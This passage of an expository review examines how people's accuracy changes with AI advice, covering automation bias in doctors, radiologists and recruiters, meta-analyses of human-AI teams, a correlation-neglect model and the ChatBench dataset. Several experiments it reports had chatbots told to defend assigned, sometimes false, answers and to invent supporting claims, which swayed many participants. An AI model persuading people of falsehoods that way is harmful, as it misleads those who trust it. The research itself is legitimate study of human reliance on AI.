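A better AI can lead people to put in less effort, which can cancel out its benefit. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, models a recruiter who can either put effort into studying an application, and be certain to judge it correctly, or go along with the AI. She makes no mistakes with a useless AI, because she studies every application, and none with a perfect AI, because she always follows it. With an AI between these extremes, she goes along with some of its mistakes, so a more precise AI can make her less accurate. The result relies on careful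 study never failing, which is too generous to recruiters, although Dell'Acqua argues that the basic tension would remain under a more realistic assumption.

He also tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who judged the mathematical ability of job applicants. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the paper's results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time with no AI, 75.4% with an AI that was right 75% of the time, and 74.4% with one that was right 85% of the time. On a fixed line with a gap of 40 points, the better AI should have added four points. Recruiters who had it spent less time on each application and were more likely to follow its recommendation. But the difference in accuracy is tiny, and Collins doubts it would replicate. Collins also notes that the instructions praised the better AI more warmly, so the wording may have affected the recruiters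 as much as the percentages did.

There are other reasons to expect *w* to fall as an AI improves. A better AI makes fewer errors, and people tend to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelling images missed a larger share of their targets when there were fewer of them, and in one study they missed more than half when only 10% of the images contained one. Paying people to stay alert also gets more expensive as errors become rarer, according to research by Bastani and Cachon described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

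The errors that remain may also be harder for people to catch. In the fact-checking experiments of *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people working without the AI's help were right on 71.3% of the claims it judged correctly and 61.5% of those it got wrong, so this gap of almost ten points didn't come from relying on the AI. When people saw the evidence the AI had found but not its verdict, their accuracy rose to 79.3% on the first set of claims and didn't fall on the second, where it was 64.0%. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar effect from "top-2 assistance" on questions where the AI had low confidence. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and didn't reliably change where it was wrong. Even with the same AI, how much people's accuracy depends on whether the AI is right can therefore vary with what they see of its work.

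A fall in *w* matters less for average accuracy as the AI gets better, because *w* applies to fewer questions. With a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, the people in Shaw and Nave's first experiment would lose about three percentage points if they stopped catching its errors altogether. They would gain almost 20 points if they solved 92.7% of the puzzles the chatbot got right, as they did when they opened the chat. A fall in *w* still matters where one missed error can do serious harm.

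### Which versions of the claim hold

Someone who adopts every AI answer scores exactly what the AI scores. If *r* is higher than *w* and neither changes, a better AI produces a better assisted score. Both results follow from arithmetic. On yes-or-no questions, adopting more of the AI's answers, right and wrong alike, must make the line steeper.

Shaw and Nave found that the gap was about 40 points on their puzzles. They did not test how people's scores change when one AI is replaced by a better one, because their chatbot's overall accuracy stayed at about half. Agarwal and colleagues came closer to testing this, and found that people's accuracy rises with the AI's quality when they know what that quality is.

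People's performance only partly follows the AI's. By the first experiment's figures, a person's accuracy rises only four points for every ten-point rise in the chatbot's. A better AI does not always make its users more accurate, since that depends on what they do with it, and Dell'Acqua's recruiters did no better with the 85% AI than with the 75% one. A person's own ability also still matters. It would stop mattering only if *r* reached 1 and *w* fell to 0, and even the frequent users with 30 seconds per puzzle, who depended on the chatbot about as heavily as anyone in the three experiments, were at 0.71 and 0.12.

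## Whether people can tell good AI advice from bad

A person can be sure of doing at least as well with AI as she would alone only if she notices when the AI is wrong. She might find a fault in the answer or remember that the same AI has misled her before. Jones and colleagues tested people on both, with puzzles such as this one. A sourdough starter doubles in size every day. On which day is it half as big as it will be on day 10? The tempting answer is day 5, but the correct answer is day 9.

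### Finding the fault in an answer

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions and rated their confidence. They got about half right. They then had five conversations with a chatbot, each time discussing a question for up to five minutes and answering it again. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to defend and allowed it to make things up. They also warned participants that the chatbot might not always be correct.

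In conversations where people could not use the chatbot's track record to tell whether it was right, those who disagreed with it switched to its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 71% when it was wrong. The gap depended on how confident they had been in their first answer. Jones and colleagues estimate that people who were 50% confident accepted false corrections about as readily as true ones, while people who were 90% confident accepted true corrections more often by about 17 percentage points. But even people who started with the right answer and were 90% confident in it gave it up about 60% of the time when the chatbot disagreed.

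Knowing something about the subject seems to help people see through a bad argument, but people who ask a chatbot because they don't know the subject lack that advantage. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability got more questions right, but they were no harder to persuade.

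In one experiment, participants were better at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones when they could question it than when they saw only a one-line message naming an answer. When the message contradicted them and they had no feedback, those who saw only the message adopted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones. Those who could question the chatbot adopted 81% of its right answers and 48% of its wrong ones. Some false answers are hard to defend. GPT-4.5, the OpenAI model used in the first three experiments, conceded in 54% of the conversations in which it had to argue that the sourdough was half-size on day 5.

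### Learning from the AI's record

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation with a chatbot. In the last conversation, the chatbot always disagreed with the student on a question she had been unsure about. It persuaded her 95% of the time if it had been right in all four earlier conversations, 80% if it had been right in two, and 61% if it had been right in none. In the second experiment, students weren't told the right answers, and the chatbot's earlier accuracy made no difference to how often it persuaded them (90%, 88% and 89%).

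The third experiment, with 420 students, made persuasion harder by ending with the question that each student had answered correctly and most confidently. Students were 95% sure of these answers on average, and the chatbot always argued for a wrong one. Among students who had received feedback, 67% switched to the wrong answer when the chatbot had previously been reliable, compared with 21% when it had been unreliable. Without feedback, only 38% switched when the chatbot had been reliable. Feedback had taught students which chatbot to believe, and they kept believing the reliable one when it was wrong. The rare errors of a very accurate AI may be persuasive for the same reason.

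People didn't respond to the chatbot's record, but there is no reason to think they preferred the worse adviser, because the gap between that 38% and the always-wrong chatbot's 48% could easily be chance.

In the second experiment, students did rate the always-wrong chatbot as making more incorrect statements than the always-right one, but then followed both equally often. In the first, students gave the always-wrong chatbot 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, although it had just persuaded 61% of them. Jones and colleagues suggest that people can be sure enough to reject an answer without being sure enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable, at least until someone tells them the truth.

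People rarely get quick, clear feedback outside a laboratory. Someone who takes a chatbot's career advice may wait years for the result, and even then won't know how much the advice contributed. On the other hand, these students had no money at stake, and their chatbot was instructed to persuade them. An AI that is wrong by accident may defend its error less skilfully, so the 48% is not an estimate of how often people accept errors in everyday use.

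### Human and AI advisers

Unlike Shaw and Nave, Jones and colleagues tested whether people would defer to a person in the same way as to an AI. They ran a fourth experiment with 386 adults online, in which some participants served as advisers and argued for whatever answer the researchers assigned them. In other conversations, the adviser was GPT-5, a later OpenAI model. Everyone who received advice also received feedback.

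In the first conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, and human advisers persuaded 50%. People's trust in the AI started high, so it had much more room to fall than to rise. In the last conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. A good record made little difference for human advisers, who persuaded 51% of people with one and 45% without one.

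Human advisers also succeeded more often when they argued for a true answer (65% of the time) than for a false one (33%). The rates for GPT-5 were 78% and 63%. The gap was larger for the human advisers, but the experiment was too small to show that this difference between people and AI is real.

People may defer to AI for reasons other than its being AI. GPT-5 wrote messages about four times as long as the human advisers' and used mathematics in 59% of its conversations, compared with 13% of theirs. Nobody told participants who was advising them, and about half of those with a human adviser thought it was an AI. They deferred to their adviser about as often as those who guessed correctly. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a medical experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled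 some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice lowered accuracy under either label.

### Saying "I don't know"

Someone who doubts the AI's answer but can't find a better one could decline to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues let participants do this in all five of their experiments. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Few people describe such details online, so the AI model used in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always answered incorrectly.

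In the first two experiments, participants were not paid for right answers. Access to the AI cut "I don't know" responses from 36% to 6% in the first, with a similar drop in the second. In the last three, some participants earned ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money by saying "I don't know". The table gives the results in percent.

| Experiment | Money at stake | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
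|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, advice on request | No | 17 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| Third, advice on request | Yes | 21 | 2 | 33 | 17 |
| Fourth, advice on request | No | 32 | 2 | 28 | 11 |
| Fourth, advice on request | Yes | 41 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| Fifth, advice shown automatically | No | 35 | 1 | 27 | 7 |
| Fifth, advice shown automatically | Yes | 39 | 7 | 27 | 14 |

People with access to the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have used its answer in place of a right one they would have given alone, not just to fill gaps in their knowledge.

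Only the third experiment measured confidence, on a scale of 0 to 100. When no money was at stake, confidence averaged 29.6 without the AI and 75.9 with it. When money was at stake, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5. Confidence also rose among the students in Jones and colleagues' first experiment. On the last question, it rose from 21% to 76% while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. Shaw and Nave's finding that advice raises confidence more than accuracy therefore holds for other questions and other chatbots.

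In the fourth experiment, participants requested advice on 4.5 of the six questions when money was at stake, compared with 5.3 when it wasn't. Under the payment rule in the fifth experiment, participants without the AI would have lost about 0.7 cents per question on average, and those who saw its answers would have lost about 6.5 cents. Both groups would have lost nothing by answering "I don't know" every time.

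Because the advice was almost always wrong, the experiments show clearly that even a worthless answer can stop people from admitting ignorance. They can't show whether people tell good advice from bad, since that requires some good advice. A participant who rejected all the AI's advice would have looked as skilful as one who could spot its errors. The improvement with financial incentives is ambiguous for the same reason, because any extra suspicion of the AI would have raised scores. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" as much when the advice is usually right.

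### Doctors and nurses given wrong advice

Film trivia and puzzles are a harsh test because most people have no training in them. Radiologists are trained to read mammograms, and Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, wrong suggestions cut the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8%. The drop was smaller for very experienced radiologists, from 82.3% to 45.5%, but they still got more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions wrong.

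Training people to use AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the difference on the other three was about 28 points. The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so it can't show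 whether the doctors who were given errors scored lower than they would have without it.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) reports a study in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses rated their concern about intensive-care patients, with and without an AI's prediction of an emergency. Compared with working unaided, they did 53% to 67% better when the predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. These percentages are changes in a score based on the ratings, not in the share of patients judged correctly. The AI did badly on some cases that the participants found easy alone. In principle they could have corrected it, but they misjudged those cases too when they saw its predictions.

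The best evidence that expertise protects people comes from skin diagnosis. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), Xu, Hu and colleagues had 623 members of the public judge whether moles were cancerous, with help from an AI that was right on ten of 12 images. When a language model explained the AI's answer, people's accuracy rose by 13.4 points if the answer was right and fell by 21.1 points if it was wrong. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the people who did worst without the AI deferred to it most. Xu, Hu and colleagues also asked 153 primary care doctors to name skin diseases from photographs, and the doctors did not lose accuracy when the AI was wrong.

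But wrong advice could lower these doctors' accuracy by at most 11.5 points, because without the AI their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. The public had the easier task of choosing between two answers and started near 70%. It is fairer to compare the doctors with the 320 medical students who did the same task. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI, reports that the students deferred to wrong advice more than the doctors did, which suggests that clinical experience offers some protection.

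Studies that only count how often doctors agree with a wrong AI can exaggerate its influence. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without an AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted observations, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched its error in 93 of those 120 (77.5%). In 81 of the 93, however, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, so only 12 went from right to wrong.

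Those 12 are a tiny share of all the observations, but a much larger share of the AI errors that pathologists could have caught because their own diagnosis was right. After seeing the AI's answer, pathologists were right on 26 of the 120 observations where it was wrong, and on one they gave a different wrong answer. Their own diagnosis was therefore right on at most 39 (26 + 12 + 1), and they gave it up for the AI's wrong one in at least 31% of those cases. They caught few of the AI's errors mainly because they found the same cases hard.

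Doctors can sense that an AI answer is poor and still fail to act on that. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who saw a biased answer from a language model tended to rate it neutrally or negatively, yet they often kept their original diagnosis or did worse. Seeing the model's reasoning didn't help. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 65 of 185 medical students became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated AI's influence higher than students whose accuracy didn't change. They could tell that AI had influenced them, but apparently not whether it had made them more accurate.

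### When people reject or rework the advice

Bad advice does not always make experts perform worse. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical care physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians had to choose doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. An AI recommended one combination. By the standards of a panel of five specialists, physicians who always followed the AI would have chosen an optimal treatment 31.8% of the time. Physicians who saw its advice actually did so 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% without AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

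Physicians with AI were good at judging when to adjust its recommendation, but not when to accept it exactly. When the recommendation was poor, 38.8% of their choices were one step away from it, for example with a little more fluid, compared with 25.5% of choices by physicians without AI. In these cases, a plan one step away was much more likely to be optimal than a distant one. When the recommendation was good, only 21.3% of their choices were one step away, compared with 48.7% for physicians without AI. They also chose the AI's exact plan more often than physicians without AI did (26.8% against 8.0%), but this increase was no greater when the plan was good.

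The physicians were telling good advice from bad, and a study that recorded only whether they accepted or overrode the AI would not have shown this. The AI also made these errors itself, whereas in most of the other experiments the researchers planted them. But adjusting the AI's answer works only when the answer can be changed by small amounts. A physician can improve a nearly right dose by changing it slightly, whereas someone who suspects a wrong diagnosis has to find another one.

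People can also trust good advice too little. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, participants who saw only a one-line answer rejected three quarters of the correct answers that contradicted them. Marcoccia and colleagues cite older research in which people moved only about a third of the way toward an adviser's estimate, although averaging it with their own would have been more accurate. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports AI aversion, or distrust of a correct output, in 52.9% of cases for an AI without tools and 4.6% for one with them. But physicians ranked the answers against each other, and the researchers counted anything below first place as distrust, so a correct answer could count as distrusted because the physician preferred another one.

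These findings conflict with the rest less than they seem to. People stick to their answer when they have already committed to it, feel sure of it, and get no argument against it. Someone who asks a chatbot because she is stuck has no answer to defend, and the chatbot gives her both an answer and reasons for it.

### Difficulty, time and visible errors

People are worse at judging AI advice when it is harder to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users defer to AI more as its answers become harder to verify independently. Time pressure also increased the AI's influence on people's final judgments in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI advice in pathology. Participants with more professional experience relied on the AI less, but according to the study, they may also have ignored accurate advice.

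Seeing an AI fail makes people slightly more cautious about using it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams, with one, three or five failures. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. If the tool kept succeeding at the same rate, a chance would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. Bids fell by six cents while the value fell by 20. However, participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their ability to do it.

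The researchers expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complex ones, because an AI that fails at easy things is harder to predict. The bids were 23 and 25 cents, too close to show a difference. People apparently noticed how many errors the AI made but learned little from which diagrams it got wrong. That would make it hard to learn which of an AI's answers to doubt, since someone who knows only that an AI is right 70% of the time can't tell which answers are wrong.

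Feedback helps people judge AI systems, and expertise helps them judge individual answers, but only if they apply that expertise before seeing the AI's answer. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, when the AI was wrong, both the public and primary care doctors did worse if they saw its suggestion first. Xu told Zewe that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and checks the AI against it, while a non-expert may use the same explanation to form an opinion. A doctor who reads the AI's answer before examining the photograph is closer to the non-expert's position.

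## When people with AI do worse, or better, than the AI alone

In many experiments, people with an excellent AI do much worse than the AI does alone. Some never ask it, some reject its correct answers, and some ask in a way that produces a poor answer. These results are the main empirical objection to the claim that people's performance closely follows the AI's quality, since that claim implies they would do about as well as the AI.

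### Averages over hundreds of experiments

In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments that had scored people alone, AI alone and the two together. To test for complementarity, they compared each combination with whichever of the two had done better alone. The Living Library's summary of the paper, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, gives the average difference in standard deviations (*g*) as −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07, so the combinations did worse. They still did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64).

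Whether combining people with AI helped depended largely on which performed better alone. The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI, but adding a person lowered the AI's score when the AI was better. Combinations also tended to lose on decisions and do better on creative tasks. MIT Sloan lists creative work with generative AI among the most promising uses. Combinations lost on average, but *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising AI systems, points out that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss.

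Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI and found a loss again. They used AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the results, and by late October 2026 they had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people without it (*g* = 0.53) but did worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is less secure, because only 54 of the 451 experiments had tested the AI alone and leaving out eight outliers shrinks the loss to −0.20. The comparison is also slightly biased against the combination. When people and AI are about equally good, chance determines which of them scores higher in a given experiment, and the combination is compared with that higher score.

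Both meta-analyses are compatible with people scoring higher when the AI is better. If people's accuracy rises more slowly than the AI's, as the figures from Shaw and Nave's first experiment imply, people using a much better AI will score below it even though it helps them. The newer meta-analysis fits this pattern, since people gained most over working alone when the AI was stronger than they were.

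People may also do better with practice than these experiments suggest. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 result. In a typical experiment, people answered about 30 questions in a single session and got no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with feedback. When the AI explained its answers but people got no feedback, people with AI did clearly worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (*g* = 0.30), but that estimate comes from 24 comparisons and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the papers varied feedback within an experiment, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. It is consistent with Jones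 and colleagues' finding that students learned which chatbot to believe only when someone told them the right answers.

### Right answers that people did not use

In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through written cases, and half of the doctors had access to GPT-4. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone, prompted by the researchers, scored about 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

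In a 2025 study by Bean and colleagues, members of the public using language models did worse than the models alone. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. The models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was no better than people without them. The users often left out details that the models needed, and they did not always recognize the right suggestion among others.

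These results are compatible with people often deferring to the AI. A model may correctly diagnose meningitis when a researcher enters the whole case, but suggest a migraine to someone who types only that she has a bad headache. If she accepts that diagnosis, her accuracy reflects the answer she received rather than the model's accuracy on complete cases, which is what a benchmark measures.

Radiologists don't have to describe the image to the AI, but they can still misuse its advice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse in some circumstances, because the radiologists combined the predictions badly with what they already knew. In-Mind describes similar shortfalls among baggage screeners and people judging whether two photographs show the same face. It suggests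 that people treat an AI as less accurate than it is, even after seeing its accuracy figures.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Accurate advice can also mislead people if they count the same evidence twice. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, or odds of 1 to 1. A blood test triples the odds, and her own examination then cuts them to a quarter of that. The odds are now 3 to 4, a probability of 43%, so she concludes that the patient is probably healthy. Then an AI that has seen only the blood test interprets it correctly and reports odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the disease. If she treats this as new evidence, she counts the test a second time, which raises the odds to 9 to 4, or 69%, and she changes her mind.

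Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) use it to work out when a person should decide alone, when she should have an AI's help, and when the AI should decide alone.

In the model, both answers to a yes-or-no question are equally likely at the start. The evidence consists of separate cues, such as a test result or a symptom. The person and the AI each have some of the cues, and they may share a few. Each one's capability is the total informativeness of the cues they have. A person with capability *p* who works alone is right with probability Φ(√(*p*/2)), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. A person with a capability of 1 is therefore right 76% of the time, and a person with a capability of 2 is right 84% of the time.

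Overlap, *s*, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. Trust, *t*, is how much of the AI's evidence she counts, with 1 meaning that she takes it at face value. She adds up the log-odds, which is the same as multiplying the odds in the doctor's example, and answers yes if the total is positive. Suppose she ignores the overlap completely and the AI has capability *m*. Her accuracy with the AI is then:

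- Φ((*p* + *tm*) / √(2*p* + 2*t*(*t* + 2*s*)*m*))

The numerator is how far the evidence points toward the truth on average, and the denominator is how much it varies by chance. Greater overlap increases only the denominator, because a misleading cue that she and the AI share misleads her twice.

Suppose someone is right 76% of the time alone, takes the AI at face value and already has 90% of its evidence. As the AI's own accuracy rises from 50% to 65%, her accuracy with it falls from 76% to about 75%, because the AI gives her more evidence to count twice and very little that is new. As the AI improves further, the new evidence begins to outweigh the double-counting. Her accuracy returns to 76% when the AI's reaches 74%, and from about 77% the AI is more accurate alone than she is with it.

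The table shows which arrangement is best for this person at different levels of AI accuracy, calculated from Kong and colleagues' formulas.

| Share of the AI's evidence she already has | How much of it she counts | She does best alone if the AI is right | She does best with the AI if it is right | The AI does best alone if it is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | All | Never | Less than 82% of the time | More than 82% |
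| 50% | Half | Never | Less than 80% | More than 80% |
| 90% | All | Less than 74% | 74% to 77% | More than 77% |
| 90% | Half | Less than 71% | 71% to 77% | More than 77% |

Trusting the AI less protects a person from a weak AI that mostly repeats what she knows, but it also means the AI doesn't have to be as strong to do better without her. If she correctly allowed for the overlap in what they know and gave the AI the right weight, she would never do worse than she or the AI would alone. So in this model, people with AI do worse than one of the two would alone because of how they combine the evidence.

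But the effect is small. In this model, double-counting never puts a person who takes the AI at face value more than about 1.4 percentage points below her unaided accuracy. She could lose more only if she gave the AI's evidence too much weight. The model therefore shows that a better AI can lower its user's accuracy, but double-counting can't explain shortfalls as large as those in the medical trials.

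### GPT-4o and Llama in ChatBench

Kong and colleagues looked for these effects in ChatBench, a 2025 dataset by Chang, Anderson and Hofman. Online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with a randomly assigned model, either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The workers in this analysis answered each question alone, discussed it with the model and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%.

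Workers with GPT-4o answered 85.1% of questions correctly, while its recommendations were right 88.4% of the time. In 1,160 answers, they corrected 51 of its errors but answered incorrectly 89 times when it was right, so they ended up with 38 fewer correct answers than GPT-4o alone. Workers with Llama answered 79.5% correctly, about the same as the 78.7% accuracy of its recommendations.

By these counts, people were right on about 91% of the questions where GPT-4o was right and 38% of those where it was wrong. For Llama, the figures were 92% and 33%. People responded to the two models in almost the same way, and Kong and colleagues' own test found no reliable difference. A ten-point difference in the accuracy of the models' recommendations therefore became a difference of almost six points in their users' accuracy. This result supports Shaw and Nave's claim with a comparison their experiments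 lacked, between a better AI and a worse one.

Kong and colleagues nevertheless estimate that workers gave the AI's evidence only 0.285 of its ideal weight. Workers who discount the AI this much can still end up adopting its answer, because its evidence can be very strong. The researchers measured the strength of that evidence by how often the AI got a question right in about 50 attempts. If it was right every time, they gave its answer log-odds of 5.3. Multiplying by 0.285 reduces this to 1.5, which is still higher than the log-odds of 1.3 for the workers' most confident answers, which were right 79% of the time.

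The ideal is also hard to meet, because a worker saw only one conversation and couldn't know that the model would give the same answer 50 times out of 50. Some of what Kong and colleagues call undertrust may therefore be a reasonable response to having less information than the researchers.

Workers could have been more accurate by following GPT-4o more often. When their first answer differed from GPT-4o's, they followed the model about 70% of the time. The researchers simulated a rule that picked whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the model's record on the question. It followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements and would have raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. With Llama, the same kind of rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers. Unlike the rule, workers could read and judge the model's reasoning, which apparently mattered more with the weaker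 model.

There is little sign that double-counting did harm. In this model, when trust is this low, an AI can make a person less accurate only if she already had more than 86% of its evidence. Kong and colleagues' two methods give different estimates of the overlap, 7% or 48% for GPT-4o and 13% or 37% for Llama, but all are far below 86%. With their preferred method, they found the most overlap in mathematics (20%) and essentially none in moral reasoning.

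*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed the same dataset but found that people did better with GPT-4o than it did alone, the opposite of Kong and colleagues' result. The results differ mainly because the two groups measured the AI differently. Riedl and Weidmann used the models' scores when they answered the questions alone, which were 71% for GPT-4o and 39% for Llama. Kong and colleagues scored the recommendations that workers received in the chat, and left out almost a quarter of the answers because the model had never settled on a recommendation. By Riedl and Weidmann's measure, the gap between the models was 32 points when they worked alone and about six when people used them. A gap in benchmark scores can therefore exaggerate how much more one model will help its users than another.

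Riedl and Weidmann think the conversation itself helps. People improved even on questions the model could not solve alone, and those whose messages took more account of what the AI knew got better replies. Skill at working with AI was only moderately related to skill at solving the questions alone. AI assistance shrank the differences in ability between people by 59%, but the best unaided performers still tended to do best with AI.

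Some of this apparent teamwork may still be copying. A model that fails a question when a researcher asks it directly may get it right in a conversation, perhaps because it writes out more of its reasoning. Someone who copied that answer would seem to have helped solve a problem that the AI could not. It would help to know how often the model had already given the right answer in the chat when people succeeded on these questions.

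### Quiz teams and court reviewers

Experts have also outperformed the AI systems they were using. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed teams with AI systems. On one type of question, the players agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI systems with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Picking one of the two AI answers at random would have scored 59.4%, and always picking the better one would have scored 77.6%.

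The question writers had targeted the weaknesses of both people and AI, so each made many errors that the other could correct. The 16 AI systems varied widely, from 30% to 80% accuracy, and a team that knew which one was best and always copied it might have done almost as well. But when a team's two systems disagreed, the rate at which teams picked the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the rounds. Teams were weakest when one system gave the same wrong answer as they did, and then rejected a right answer from the other system 64.5% of the time.

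Law students did well on a very different task, reviewing default judgments, which are rulings against people who have not responded to a lawsuit. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 students checked debt-collection cases from Los Angeles against seven legal requirements. Some of them had an assistant built on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The assistant recommended a decision on each requirement and quoted the supporting lines of the case file.

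Averaged over the seven requirements, students were right about 88% of the time without the assistant and 94% with it. The assistant alone was right about 93% of the time. Students with the assistant scored one to three points higher than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also worked about a quarter faster than those without it. The clearest improvement was in catching creditors who had asked for more than their original complaint allowed. Students with the assistant caught 17 of these 18 cases, while students without it caught 11.

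Both groups could check an answer against something other than the AI's word. The students had the case file and could use a quoted line to find where to look. The players had years of trivia knowledge and a second AI system. In both studies, people and AI also made different mistakes. If they had made the same ones, combining them would have gained nothing. Only the quiz teams committed to an answer beforehand, so doing that was not essential.

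People with AI can outperform both the AI and people without it, even if they don't get better at catching errors. Riedl and Weidmann re-analysed a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which 1,621 people judged the sentiment of texts or solved logic problems. Those with AI received fixed advice and explanations but could not ask it questions. On average, they did better than both unaided people and the AI. Yet on every question that the AI got wrong, they did worse than people without it. They did better overall because they gained so much on the questions it got right, and that advantage would shrink with an AI that made more errors.

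### Copying answers and holding back

People can copy every AI answer they read and still underuse the AI. Suppose a student opens a chatbot on half of her questions and accepts whatever it says. If the chatbot's accuracy improves from 80% to 95%, her score rises by only 7.5 percentage points, because she answers the other half herself. A researcher analyzing all her answers would conclude that she gives the chatbot much less weight than it deserves, even though she never questions it. Shaw and Nave's participants behaved somewhat like this. They left the chatbot closed on almost half of the puzzles but mostly followed it when they opened it.

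It also matters whether people already have their own answer when they get the AI's advice. The quiz teams adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time when they had no answer of their own or were not confident in the one they had, and the AI was right in 73.4% of those cases. When they were highly confident, they kept their own answer 38.1% of the time. ChatBench's workers had all committed to an answer before the chat, which may be one reason they rejected GPT-4o's answer in about 30% of disagreements.

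Rejecting an AI's answers improves accuracy only if people can tell which ones are wrong. A law student who doubts a recommendation can check the date of the last payment in the file. A patient who doubts a chatbot's diagnosis usually has no test result to compare it with, so she may reject a right answer as easily as a wrong one. If she accepted all the chatbot's answers, she would match its accuracy on the symptoms she described, but she would still do badly if she had left out an important symptom, such as a stiff neck.

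## When following the AI is reasonable

If an AI is more accurate than a person and she can't spot its errors, she does best to accept all its answers. Her score then rises and falls with the AI's accuracy, just as it would if she were careless. Shaw and Nave call surrender an abdication of reasoning, but also write that it is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a statistically better system can be the best policy. Whether their participants were wrong to follow the chatbot depends on what they had reason to believe about it and how much time and effort they would have needed to check its answers.

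### The odds in a disagreement

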